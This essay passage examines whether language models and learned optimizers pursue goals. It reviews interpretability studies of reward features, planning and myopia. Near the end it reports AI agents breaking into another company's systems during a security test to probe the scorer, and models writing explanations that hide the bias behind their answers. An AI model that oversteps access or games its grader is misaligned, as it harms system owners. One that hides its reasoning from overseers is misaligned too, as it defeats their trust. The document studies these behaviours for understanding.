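
Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for Q-learning inside Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model, Llama 3 70B. Their main task has the same form as the rooms and drawers above. Llama chose Left or Right to enter an "Apple" or an "Orange" state, which gave no reward, and then chose Left or Right again for a reward. The rewards and transitions were deterministic. The researchers prompted Llama to maximize reward and to explore early on. They ran the task 100 times, with 30 episodes each, and picked the actions at random in the first seven episodes of each run.

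Llama did clearly better than chance and often found the best sequence of choices. The 8-billion-parameter version stayed roughly at chance. To find out what kind of learner the larger model resembled, Demircan and colleagues fitted three simple models to its choices and scored each by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave them, so lower is better:

| Model of Llama's choices | Score |
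|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2729 |
| Myopic learner (immediate reward only) | 2864 |
| Repeats its most frequent past choices | 5745 |

The repetition model did worse than guessing. Q-learning beat the myopic learner by 135 in total, which is strong evidence that Llama takes later rewards into account. But there were several thousand choices, and Q-learning gave Llama's actual choices a probability only 2 or 3% higher on average, so the two models are hard to tell apart on most single choices.

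To study Llama's internal computation, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder for each of its 80 blocks (layers). A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct a larger model's internal vectors (here 8,192 numbers per token) as combinations of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The training data included versions of the task in which the rewards or transitions changed halfway, because such changes cause large TD errors. Features that tracked immediate rewards and Q-values emerged gradually through the blocks. One feature in block 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error of the fitted Q-learner, and its activation jumped when an unexpected reward or state occurred.

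Demircan and colleagues then set this feature to zero before each choice. Llama earned significantly less and behaved less like a Q-learner. When they instead switched off the feature in the same block that was least correlated with the TD error, Llama's behavior did not become less like Q-learning. Forcing the TD feature to a strongly negative value also weakened the later features' correlations with Q-values, as one would expect if the later blocks use the error to compute those values.

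Like the task-vector experiments, this intervention provides causal evidence, but the evidence is limited. A correlation of 0.58 accounts for about a third of the variation in the feature. The control is also lenient, since a feature unrelated to the task may not matter for anything. Switching off an equally active feature with another role in the task would have been a harder test. Demircan and colleagues note that they studied one model, that their autoencoders work only for the task they were trained on, and that they don't know which circuit computes the error.

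### Value without a stake in it

In their second experiment, the researchers trained 50 separate Q-learning programs to reach a goal on a 5-by-5 grid, with a reward of +1 at the goal and −1 for every other step. Llama read the record of a program's moves and rewards and predicted the program's next move, but made no moves of its own. Its predictions improved as the record grew. They were worse when the researchers replaced the rewards with random ones and left the moves alone, so Llama was using the rewards and not just copying sequences.

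The researchers again found features that tracked Q-values and TD errors. When they switched off four features from block 40 onwards, each correlated with the TD error at 0.75 or higher, Llama predicted the program's moves much less accurately. Switching off unrelated features barely changed its accuracy.

Llama represents how good each square is for the program whose next step it has to predict, not for itself, much as a chess commentator can see which move is best for White without caring who wins. So a feature that tracks value and affects the network's outputs doesn't show that the network pursues the reward.

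The third experiment had no reward. Llama read 401 steps of a random walk through a network of 15 points arranged in three clusters and predicted the next point. An update related to Q-learning's, but without reward, can learn the successor representation, a table that records, for every pair of points, how often a walk from the first will visit the second, with later visits given less weight. Llama's features correlated better with this table (up to 0.62) than with a table of which point follows which (0.49). Their correlation with the TD errors from learning the successor representation reached 0.60, compared with 0.18 for a measure of surprise.

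Switching off the best-matching feature, in block 64, lowered Llama's prediction accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. This drop is larger than it looks because the next point is chosen at random from about four neighbors, so the best possible accuracy is about 25%.

In this experiment, TD learning is a way to predict events several steps ahead. Demircan and colleagues suggest that next-token prediction favors TD learning because it helps a model represent its environment over longer stretches. On this account, a text predictor could acquire such a mechanism without outer training ever selecting it for earning reward.

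*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a similar structure in individual neurons. It reports that a small set of neurons carries most of the reward information in a model's internal states. "Value neurons" encode expected reward and "dopamine neurons" encode the prediction error. The positions of the value neurons carry over between datasets and models, and interventions tied these neurons specifically to reward signals. The paper proposes using them to estimate the model's confidence with little computation, which suggests that their "value" is close to the chance that an attempt will succeed. That estimate would be useful both to an agent trying to succeed and to a forecaster only predicting the outcome, so it doesn't by itself show that the model pursues success.

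### Navigation from memory

Some transformers learn from reward by methods other than Q-learning. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a three-layer transformer on navigation tasks modeled on experiments with rodents. The prompt recorded where another agent had been, what it did there, where it ended up and whether it found a reward. The transformer then had to choose the best action from a given position, and outer training corrected it with the right answer. Each new environment had unfamiliar codes for the positions and a reward in a different place.

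On a 5-by-5 grid, the transformer performed nearly perfectly after the record included the reward only once. Q-learning programs trained repeatedly on the same records did substantially worse. When the record contained only a roundabout route, the transformer took a shortcut in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for a random policy. The shortcut often went through squares missing from the record.

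The transformer also did better than Q-learning in branching mazes, partly because it had learned that moves can be undone and could therefore retrace its steps to the reward. Q-learning passes value back along the path that led to the reward, so it learns nothing about how to return from a new place the explorer visits afterwards.

Fang and Rajan found that the network computes intermediate results while it reads the record, stores them in the record's tokens, and retrieves them when it has to decide. This method matches neither standard Q-learning nor standard planning with a model of the maze. The finding limits what the other studies can support, because a Q-learner can fit a network's behavior well even when the network uses a different method.

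The transformer has a good map and reliably goes to the reward. But the reward enters the prompt as a fact about one location, and outer training always treated the route to that location as the correct answer. If the training answers had led away from the reward, the same architecture would have learned to avoid it, presumably with an equally good map.

### Scores in the prompt as a policy gradient

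A more practical use of reward in prompts is to show a language model several of its earlier answers to the same question, each with a score, and ask for a better one. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) compares this with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. Policy-gradient methods directly change a policy's weights in the direction that raises the expected reward. REINFORCE makes each sampled answer more likely in proportion to how far its reward is above a baseline, usually the average reward.

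They construct attention weights that do something similar to the vector from which the model computes its next output. The key of each example holds its score $r_i$, the query holds a 1, and the value holds the answer itself as a vector $y_i$. One linear attention layer then computes

$$h_{\text{out}} = h + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,y_i$$

Suppose two answers, represented by the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), have scores of 80 and 60, and $\eta$ is 0.1. If the layer receives each score minus the average, +10 and −10, it shifts $h$ by (0.5, −0.5), towards the better answer and away from the worse one. If it receives the raw scores, it shifts $h$ by (4, 3), towards both.

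The match with REINFORCE is therefore exact only if the scores are centered and the output layer compares $h$ directly with the answer vectors, without a matrix in between. It also assumes a single layer of linear attention. Kaneko and Baldwin state that they prove what attention can do, and that a trained model need not use these weights. They also prove a limit on how much one such update can shift the output probabilities, but they don't prove that repeated rounds keep improving the score.

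They also tested five real, open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each model saw eight outputs with raw scores for problems from a reading benchmark and a mathematics benchmark. The higher an output's score, the more its probability tended to rise, with rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.74. When they shuffled the scores among the outputs, the correlations were within 0.03 of zero.

Kaneko and Baldwin conclude that the scores drive the effect, not the quality of the outputs. This follows if the near-zero correlation was between the changes and the original scores. If it was with the shuffled scores that the models had read, it would mean that the models were not following the scores. Erasing the score tokens from the later layers also disrupted the effect, which supports their conclusion. The changes in probability were similar in direction to those from one real REINFORCE step,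 with a cosine above 0.45 for every model and task. That is higher than the 0.2 that Dai and colleagues found for fine-tuning, although the two studies compare different quantities.

### Where the aim comes from

Learning from reward in a prompt is closer to pursuing a goal than fitting a line is. The regression network could only reduce squared error, but a score in a prompt can stand for anything, such as apples, correct sums, or how few words an answer uses. A model that raises whatever the score counts is therefore retargetable.

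That flexibility also suggests that the aim is not the model's own. In the two-step task, the prompt told Llama to maximize reward. In the grid world and the random walk, similar features appeared even though Llama had no reward to earn. On this evidence, Llama has a mechanism for working out what leads to what, and what a reward-seeker would value. The prompt determines whether that mechanism guides Llama's choices. One could test this by asking Llama to earn as little as possible in the same task. If it then picked the worst drawers while the TD feature still rose at every unexpectedly high reward, the feature would be tracking reward without making Llama seek it.

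An aim taken from someone else can still be an aim. An employee told to raise sales may pursue that aim competently, change methods when one fails, and stop thinking about sales after leaving the company. During the 30 episodes, Llama chose actions partly according to their later rewards and changed its choices as results came in, which is most of what pursuit requires. It is still unclear whether it chose actions because they would bring reward or because a player with those instructions would probably choose them next. Both explanations predict the same moves in a game this simple.

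The networks of Wang and Duan are different, because their input contains no instruction to seek reward. They prefer actions that have been followed by high numbers because outer training selected weights that produce this preference. But the preference is narrow. It applies only within one game, until the experimenter resets the memory, and it concerns a number in the input of a system that knows about a few arms or a small maze. Llama knows far more about the world, but in these experiments it got its objective from the prompt.

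## Whether selection for prediction or for reward favours steering

If Llama picked its actions in the two-step task because reward would follow, it was steering, meaning it chose outputs for their effects on the world rather than to predict what comes next. Training can reward steering only if a network's outputs change something that the training later scores. In pretraining, where a language model gets most of its knowledge, its outputs don't affect the text it is later scored on.

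### Predicting text that already exists

That stage is called pretraining. The training program takes a passage $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ that somebody has already written and adds up the model's losses on each next token:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}\log p_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\ldots,x_t)$$

The weights $\theta$ affect the probabilities $p_\theta$ but not the tokens. If the model predicts the wrong word, its next input is still the word that the author wrote.

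Suppose a passage begins "She opened the", and in similar texts the next word is "door" 60% of the time and "letter" 40%. Suppose also that the text after "door" is easy to predict, adding a loss of 1, while the text after "letter" is hard, adding 3. A model that gives the true probabilities has an average loss of 0.67 on this word and 1.8 on the rest, or 2.47 in total. A model that exaggerated the probability of "door", as if to get easier text, would do worse on this word and no better on the rest, because the next word would still be "letter" 40% of the time.

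The result is different if a writer uses the model for suggestions and writes "door" exactly as often as the model suggests it:

| Probability given to "door" | Total loss on existing text | Total loss if the writer follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| 90% | 2.78 | 1.53 |
| 99% | 3.65 | 1.08 |

With a compliant writer, the model can lower its loss by making the text more predictable. Ordinary gradient descent wouldn't push it to do this, because each update holds the text fixed and computes only which probabilities would have suited that text better. The pressure to steer would have to come from another process that compares models by the losses they end up with.

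Pretraining therefore gives good reason to expect myopia, meaning that the model chooses each output only for how well that output does, regardless of its effects on later ones.

### Preparing for later words

A network can prepare for later text without influencing it. The vectors that a transformer computes at one token stay available to attention at every later token, so the gradient of a later loss also adjusts the earlier computation. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, use a stricter notion of myopia that rules out this preparation too. If $\ell_i$ is the expected loss at position $i$, the weights $\tilde\theta$ are myopic when

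$$\tilde\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\tilde\theta,\ldots,\tilde\theta,\theta)$$

The last argument stands for the weights used at position $i$, and the others stand for the weights used at earlier positions. So in a myopic model, the computation at each token is the best one for predicting the next token, given the results of earlier computations.

Wu and colleagues trained myopic models by blocking the gradient from later losses to earlier computations, and compared them with ordinary ones. In an artificial task, a two-layer transformer read random numbers and occasionally had to output a sum of sines computed from the previous ten. Computing each sine when its number arrived helped with later sums but not with the current output. Even when the sum was needed only 1% of the time, the ordinary network had a loss of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic one. Always answering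 zero gave 1.26.

On ordinary text the difference was small. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 had a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the normal model gave the right token a probability about 13% higher on average. A version that couldn't use earlier tokens at all had a loss of 5.33. Most of what a small model computes for the next word is therefore also useful later, without any special preparation. The gap grew with size among models up to 2.8 billion parameters, so much larger models probably prepare more.

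None of this preparation is steering, because the text was still fixed. A passenger who packs up before the station isn't driving the train.

### Characters with aims

To predict human writing, a model has to predict people who want things. Some alignment researchers concluded in 2022 that a language model is best understood as a simulator, which can produce characters with any aims without sharing them. The same network will continue both sides of an argument, and it will let a villain's plan fail if that fits the story.

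Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, develop this view for dialogue systems. They compare the model to an improvising performer who doesn't settle on one part in advance. In their example, the model plays 20 questions as the player who thinks of an object. If the guesser gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that also fits. A person who had really thought of an object would name the same one each time. On their account, the characters can appear to have beliefs and goals, while the underlying simulator has none.

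The pretraining argument supports this view but doesn't prove it. It shows that pretraining doesn't reward an interest in what the text becomes, but the network could still have one. A network that would prefer easier text, but never had an opportunity to get it, would have the same training loss as one with no preference, so the loss alone can't rule out such a preference. It would still be surprising to find one, because it would take up capacity without improving any prediction.

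The view also has fewer implications for safety than it seems to. If a model sends threatening emails while playing a character, people still receive them. Shanahan and colleagues accept that the distinction between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot" once the role-play can affect the world. They also restrict their main claims to base models, which have had no training after pretraining, whereas the chatbots most people use have had a good deal of it.

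### When predictions change what comes next

A recommender system that predicts which articles people will click can become more accurate by learning its audience's tastes better or by changing the audience to make it easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learner takes the second route. They call an incentive hidden if acting on it would improve the learner's performance but the learner wouldn't learn to do so even with unlimited capacity and experience. The incentive in the compliant-writer example is hidden from ordinary gradient descent in this way.

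Their simplest test is a prediction problem with two random targets, both zero on average, so the best immediate guess is zero for each. If the learner guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. Suppose both have a variance of 1. Guessing zero for both gives an expected squared error of 2 per round. Guessing slightly more than 0.5 for the first target raises its expected error to about 1.25 but removes the error on the second, so it is the better policy over many rounds.

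In another test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the current round's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's by 1, so an agent gets −0.5 per round if it always defects and 0 if it always cooperates. The researchers trained a myopic agent using REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0, and it learned to defect, as intended. In the prediction problem, a model trained with ordinary gradient descent also behaved as intended, guessing near zero.

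They then added an outer selection loop called population-based training. Many copies of the learner trained in parallel, and at regular intervals the program replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changed the learning rates. The reward and the inner learning rule stayed the same. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate, and the predictors learned to make the guess that increased their immediate error.

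Krueger and colleagues separately tested two explanations for cooperation. The first is that the outer loop selects over a longer period than the inner learner does. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized total reward over a set number of rounds, cooperation appeared only if that number was greater than one. The second is that cooperation correlates with current reward, because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round. This correlation can mislead a learner even without an outer loop. Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, although only from starting conditions chosen to make this possible.

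Moving the learners between copies of the environment after each round brought cooperation almost back to the baseline, because one learner's sacrifice then benefited another. This remedy failed in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, where showing an article raised a user's interest in its topic and users drifted away from articles that bored them. Selecting recommenders for accuracy made them accurate sooner, but also changed users' interests faster and further. The simulated users were very crude, so this result shows only that the effect is possible, not how large it is in real recommenders.

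These experiments show that selection over several rounds can favor an effect that no single update favors, but they don't show that the agent pursues that effect. The cooperating agent consists of one number, which sets its probability of defecting, so it can't represent the next round or cooperate for its sake. In this respect it resembles VeLO, whose designers deliberately selected for a delayed effect.

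Language models are subject to weak versions of the same loop. People publish model-written text, some of it enters later models' training data, and developers choose which versions to build on. This gives very few rounds of selection among very few candidates, whereas population-based training needed large populations and frequent selection to have its effect. I expect the influence on any one model to be slight unless developers automate the loop.

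### Rhymes chosen in advance

Plans can be useful to a model even though pretraining doesn't reward it for changing the text, because people plan what they write and a good predictor has to anticipate their plans. If the first line of a couplet ends in "night" and the poet is heading for "light", words such as "candle" and "window" become more likely in the middle of the second line, so the best prediction of the middle depends on a guess about the end.

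Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such guesses in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They broke its activations down into sparse features, much as Demircan and colleagues did with Llama. When Haiku wrote a couplet, features for candidate rhyme words became active at the line break, before it had begun the second line. Suppressing these features and adding features for another word changed the line's ending accordingly. Making the same change at other tokens had no effect. So the model used what it represented at the line break to choose the ending.

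Haiku had also gone through further training after pretraining, so the result can't show that prediction alone produces such plans. Evidence from other models is mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that adding a vector to the activations could change the rhyme, or the answer to a question, in many language models, and describes this as implicit planning by models trained on next-token prediction. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, tested more than ten sizes of model from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. A linear probe could read the coming rhyme at the end of the first line in all three families, and more easily in larger models. But when they replaced the activations there, only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model depended on them. The other models encoded the rhyme there but didn't use it, as one would expect from the Othello and taxi results.

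*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter definition of planning, in which one representation must help cause both a later word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models met this standard in simple cases. A feature for "accountant" made them write "an" instead of "a", and removing the feature changed that choice. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even large models seldom planned far ahead.

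Where such planning exists, the model settles on a later word first and chooses earlier words to fit it, which weakens one part of the improviser comparison. But a good predictor of poets would make the same choices. If a user inserted words that ruled out "light", a poet would switch to another rhyme, and so would the predictor. The model could have acquired both the plan and its goal, the rhyme, from the people it learned to predict.

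### Look-ahead in chess

Chess is a better place to look for planning because researchers know what look-ahead should compute. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the transformer inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. Leela normally searches through many continuations, but they switched this search off, so the transformer picked a move in one forward pass. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token.

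They selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version didn't, since these were more likely to require looking ahead. In each puzzle, the player has one winning first move, the opponent replies, and the player then makes what they call the third move. To find where the network stores the information it needs, they used activation patching. They changed one detail of a position so that a different move became best, then copied the resulting activations, one square and layer at a time, into the network's computation on the original position.

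Patching the square where the third move would land had some of the strongest effects. In the tenth layer, this typically lowered a 50% probability for the right first move to about 13%. Patching the unrelated square with the largest effect lowered it only to about 37%. One attention head often moved information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Setting this one attention value to zero, out of about 1.5 million, lowered a 50% probability to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could also read the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

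The network computes a future move and uses it to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compares several lines of play, which would be closer to search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that it considers more than one sequence of moves and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varies a lot between positions. Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets" and attributes these failures to learned preferences for certain moves, which override the look-ahead.

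The version of the network that Jenner and colleagues used learned by supervised training to match the results of an earlier model's searches, not by playing games for reward. As in pretraining on text, its outputs had no effect on its training data. It developed look-ahead as a predictor because the moves it had to predict came from a process that looked ahead. That search was built to find winning moves, and the network learned to favour them from its examples.

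### Plans learned from reward

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning. Its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a planning procedure. The network's own moves determined what it saw next and what reward it got, so training could favor a push for what it would make possible later.

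Bush and colleagues used probes to look for concepts that a planner would need, then observed plans forming in the network's activations. Intervening on these plans changed the agent's behavior. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation before acting, as one would expect if it used that computation to improve its plan. The agent's planning resembled a search that runs forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

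This is stronger evidence of steering than anything in the regression networks or VeLO. The agent represents future events that its own actions will cause, and it acts on that representation. But its aim is limited to boxes in a small grid, and nothing suggests that it would try to get more puzzles or keep the program running. The interventions also changed the plan but did not test what the plan was for. A further test would be to move a target late in the puzzle and check whether the agent adjusts its plan.

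Both kinds of selection can produce planning, but they favour different plans. Reward selects for plans that work, regardless of who might have made them, while prediction selects for plans that whoever produced the data would have made, including bad ones. A network trained to continue a weak player's recorded games should play weakly, even if it could work out stronger moves.

### Graded tasks after pretraining

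Current language models are selected first for prediction, in pretraining, and then for reward. In the second stage, developers have the model write complete answers, grade them, and use reinforcement learning to make the better answers more likely. The model's input now includes tokens it wrote itself, and the grade depends on the whole answer, so training reinforces an early token according to how the rest of the answer turned out.

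Suppose that in human text, 90% of programmers start writing a program at once and 10% first write a test for it. Suppose also that a model's program works 30% of the time if it starts at once and 80% of the time if it begins with a test. A pretrained model would begin with a test about 10% of the time, so its programs would work about 35% of the time. Graded training raises the probability of beginning with a test, because those answers succeed more often, and can bring the success rate close to 80%. It favours first words that lead to a working program, even if a person would be unlikely to write them.

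So the argument for myopia no longer applies within an answer, or within a long task in which the model uses tools and reads the results. It still has some force for effects that come after the grade, since they can't raise it. But Krueger and colleagues' experiments show that an outer loop can select for such effects. For example, a company that compared versions of a chatbot by how many users came back the following month would be selecting for effects that last longer than any graded conversation.

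It is less clear what graded training changes inside the model. Demski's *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* discusses a proposal to train GPT-3 against a predictor of the votes that answers receive on question-and-answer websites. GPT-3 would continue a prompt full of spelling mistakes with more mistakes, although it could presumably spell correctly. If a little graded training made its answers better than those in its data, Demski would take this as evidence that it already knew the better answers and contained something like an inner optimizer. The claim about knowledge seems right to me, because a model has to represent the correct spelling to predict misspelled text well. The claim about an inner optimizer doesn't follow. Demski also mentions the objection that an image classifier has learned more about images than its labels reveal. Graded training could therefore work partly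 by changing which of its existing abilities the model uses, much as a prompt does.

Turner conceded that graded training could also teach a model to think about its reward or its grader, and *Physics of RL* reported that this happened in real training runs. OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a security test, and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, concluded in August 2026 that they seemed to have done so mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. A model that investigates its scorer certainly represents something about how its outputs will be judged. But one incident can't show how much of this behavior came from graded training and how much from the test itself, which asked the agents to find weaknesses in computer systems.

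A model's written reasoning doesn't record all such thoughts either. *What's the plan?* cites experiments in which researchers biased models toward a wrong answer, and the models wrote explanations that justified it without mentioning the bias. Newer reasoning models also do this. A model could likewise take the grader into account without mentioning it. To detect that, researchers would have to find the representation of the grader in the activations and change it, as they did with the rhyme words and the Sokoban plans.

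## Does a world model change the answer? The argument and the objections

The networks that planned rhymes, chess moves and box pushes all represented something that lay ahead of them. Nobody has found such a representation in VeLO. The difference suggests an argument that a world model can turn a learner that an objective has shaped into one that pursues something:

1. To pursue an outcome, a system needs a representation of that outcome and of how its own outputs bear on it.
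2. A small update rule such as VeLO has neither.
3. A large transformer has representations that could supply both.
4. The in-context learner inside the transformer uses these representations to choose its outputs, and not only to predict.
5. Selection favors that use.

If all five are true, selection can produce pursuit in a large transformer even though it produced none in VeLO.

The conclusion about VeLO needs only premises 1 and 2, while the conclusion about the transformer needs the other three. The transformer conclusion doesn't depend on premise 1, because a system that chooses outputs for their effect on an outcome is pursuing that outcome, even if other systems can pursue outcomes in other ways. Someone who thinks that thermostats have goals can therefore count VeLO as pursuing a low loss and still accept everything the argument claims about transformers. Premise 1 also doesn't help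 show that the transformer pursues anything, since it states only what pursuit requires, and a system can meet a requirement for pursuit without pursuing anything.

### Whether pursuit needs a world model

Two of the accounts of pursuit don't require a world model. The account based on past selection requires only the right history, but the contraception case showed that having a function isn't enough for pursuit. The intentional stance requires only an aim that predicts the system's behavior. It is harder to set aside because it is meant to explain what pursuit is.

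MacDermott and co-authors turned that idea into a measure. The better we can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it optimizes some quantity, the more goal-directed the system is towards that quantity. In their example, a mouse in a maze that contains cheese scores lowest if it moves at random and highest if it always makes the uniquely best move.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) tries the measure on some odd cases. If the maze contains no cheese, all routes are equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random is also behaving optimally. If a black hole replaces the cheese, every route ends in the same place. MacDermott and co-authors proved that a system scores zero for any quantity it can't affect, but whether this covers the black hole depends on how the modeler describes the outcomes. The mouse's goal is also ambiguous, because the same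 walk through the maze fits a mouse that wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

This seems too strong. The black hole example shows that a test needs a situation where different behavior would lead to different results, and an experimenter can arrange one. Swapping the cheese for another food, or feeding the mouse beforehand, would rule out some candidate goals. No series of experiments rules out every alternative, but that is true of most hypotheses.

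The world model becomes relevant again when we ask what exactly the mouse's goal is. A mouse that can smell the difference between cheddar and cream cheese can show a preference for one of them. VeLO's inputs don't reveal what a network is for, so no experiment could show that it prefers training a chess network to training one that reads X-rays. The more distinctions a system responds to, the more ways observers have to tell its possible aims apart. The behavioral account therefore doesn't require a world model, but it can ascribe only a few vague aims to a system without one.

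Another objection comes from robotics. Richens and colleagues cite Rodney Brooks's proposal that the world is its own best model, so a creature can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, with no internal representation. A robot can get out of many mazes by following the wall on its left. Their theorem limits this proposal, since an agent that is competent at long combinations of goals must have a policy that encodes how its environment works. The wall-following robot has one goal and needs no such policy. A gambler who leaves a slot machine after it stops paying doesn't need a model of the machine either, and only has to notice the payouts and remember which machine they came from. With a model, the gambler could leave before the losses began.

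Premise 1 is therefore too strict as a claim about all pursuit. It is easier to defend the weaker requirement that the system must register the outcome, or a reliable sign of it, and that something must connect this to its choices. A world model can make that connection, and so can experience of what worked, but experience alone is less likely to be enough when the range of goals is wider.

### What VeLO has in place of a world model

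VeLO might seem to meet the weaker requirement. It tracks whether the loss is falling and how much of the run is left, and a falling loss is a fair sign that the final loss will be low. Dogs also rely on signs, since they can smell food but can't detect its calories. VeLO's weights even contain a world model in the loosest sense that Zhu records, since they reflect a great deal about how training runs usually go.

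VeLO also has more practice with the effects of its own outputs than a language model gets from reading. Metz and colleagues deliberately varied those effects during meta-training. Some tasks computed gradients in only part of the space of possible weight changes, some used gradients that were out of step with the weights, and some used less precise arithmetic. An optimizer with one rigid response would have done badly on this mixture. The claim in premise 2 that VeLO has nothing concerning how its outputs affect the loss is therefore too strong.

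VeLO has no sign that distinguishes its objective from the alternatives. Metz and colleagues mention other quantities that designers can select for, such as the average loss over a run or the final loss on validation data (examples held back from training). Selecting for validation loss would favor optimizers whose networks do well on new examples. The same architecture, with the same inputs, could serve any of these objectives. Near the end of a run, for instance, the training loss may keep falling while the validation loss rises because the network has begun to memorize its training examples. VeLO's loss features would show the same improvement whichever of the two losses its designers had chosen. The choice would show up only in VeLO's weights, which would make it respond differently to the same inputs.

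VeLO also does poorly on a measure that Rajcic and Søgaard credit to Everitt and co-authors. The measure first establishes what a system can do, then how far it uses that ability for a given goal, so a weak system doesn't look aimless merely because it fails. VeLO can keep a loss low over a long run if the user tells it the run will be long, but it didn't use that ability when a run continued past its announced end.

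Premise 2 is therefore roughly right. VeLO has some practical grasp of its own effects, but it isn't known to represent the outcome that meta-training selected for.

### Representing an outcome and choosing by it

Premise 3 raises the philosophical question of whether a transformer's internal states represent anything. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that large language models satisfy key conditions of four kinds of theory of representation. Informational theories explain representation in terms of the information a state carries about a thing, and causal theories in terms of whether the thing produces the state. Structural theories explain it in terms of relations among the states that mirror relations among the things, and teleosemantic theories, such as Millikan's, in terms of what the state has the function of standing for.

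The evidence from Othello and taxi routes fits the informational theories best, because probes could read the state of the environment. The taxi networks fit the structural theories less well, because the streets they implied didn't connect as Manhattan's do. But premise 3 claims only that the representations could supply what pursuit needs. That seems safe for outcomes, but less safe for the effects of the model's own outputs, about which text contains little information.

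Premise 4 concerns dispositions to act, which Goldstein and Levinstein treat separately from representation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both in one system in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, a text grid showing walls, its own position and a goal square, and had it choose one move at a time. Rotating or reflecting the grids made no significant difference to its performance, so the model wasn't relying on incidental features of the layout.

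The researchers then looked for a map inside the model. A small nonlinear probe, applied just before the model began its written reasoning, correctly identified the contents of roughly 70 to 75% of the squares. The recovered map placed the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions on average, and it often missed walls.

If the goal is directly to the right but this decoded map puts it up and to the right, moving up is a mistake on the real grid but a good move on the decoded one. On average, 58% of the model's mistakes were good moves on its decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of its failures came from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

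The numbers support that conclusion only weakly, though it may well be true. In the example, one of the three possible mistakes would fit the decoded map by chance. About 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, against 83% on the decoded one, which is odd if the decoded map was guiding them. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reducing the map to a single most likely position for the model and the goal discards its uncertainty. Allowing several likely positions did improve the fit, but it also made the test easier to pass.

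Editing the model's activations would give better evidence than probing them. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different position. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced every layer at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the move. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the map that the probe found, and they leave that causal link open.

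Some of the model's choices had little to do with the goal. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched the key every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but 75% of the model's mistakes were moves towards it. On grids with two equally good routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key in 67% of runs, compared with about half if it had been indifferent. It also reached the goal slightly less often than on matching grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress from text about games.

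These results concern the whole network rather than an in-context learner, because the prompt stated the rules, the map and the goal, leaving no new function to learn from examples. The nearest evidence about an in-context learner is still Llama's reward-tracking features, which affected its choices but also appeared when it was only predicting another program's moves. Premise 4 therefore has no direct support in a language model if it is about the learner, but it has some if it is about the network, mostly from narrow systems such as those that play chess and Sokoban.

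### Which kind of selection favors it

For current language models, "selection" in premise 5 could mean either pretraining or graded training. The premise is plausible for graded training, which scores the results of the model's own outputs, but unsupported for pretraining, which scores predictions of existing text.

On this view, VeLO was selected for distant effects but had almost no representations for that selection to act on. A pretrained transformer has the representations VeLO lacked, but it was not selected for distant effects. Graded training after pretraining combines the two in one network. The argument is strongest there, and its strength depends on the selection as much as on the world model.

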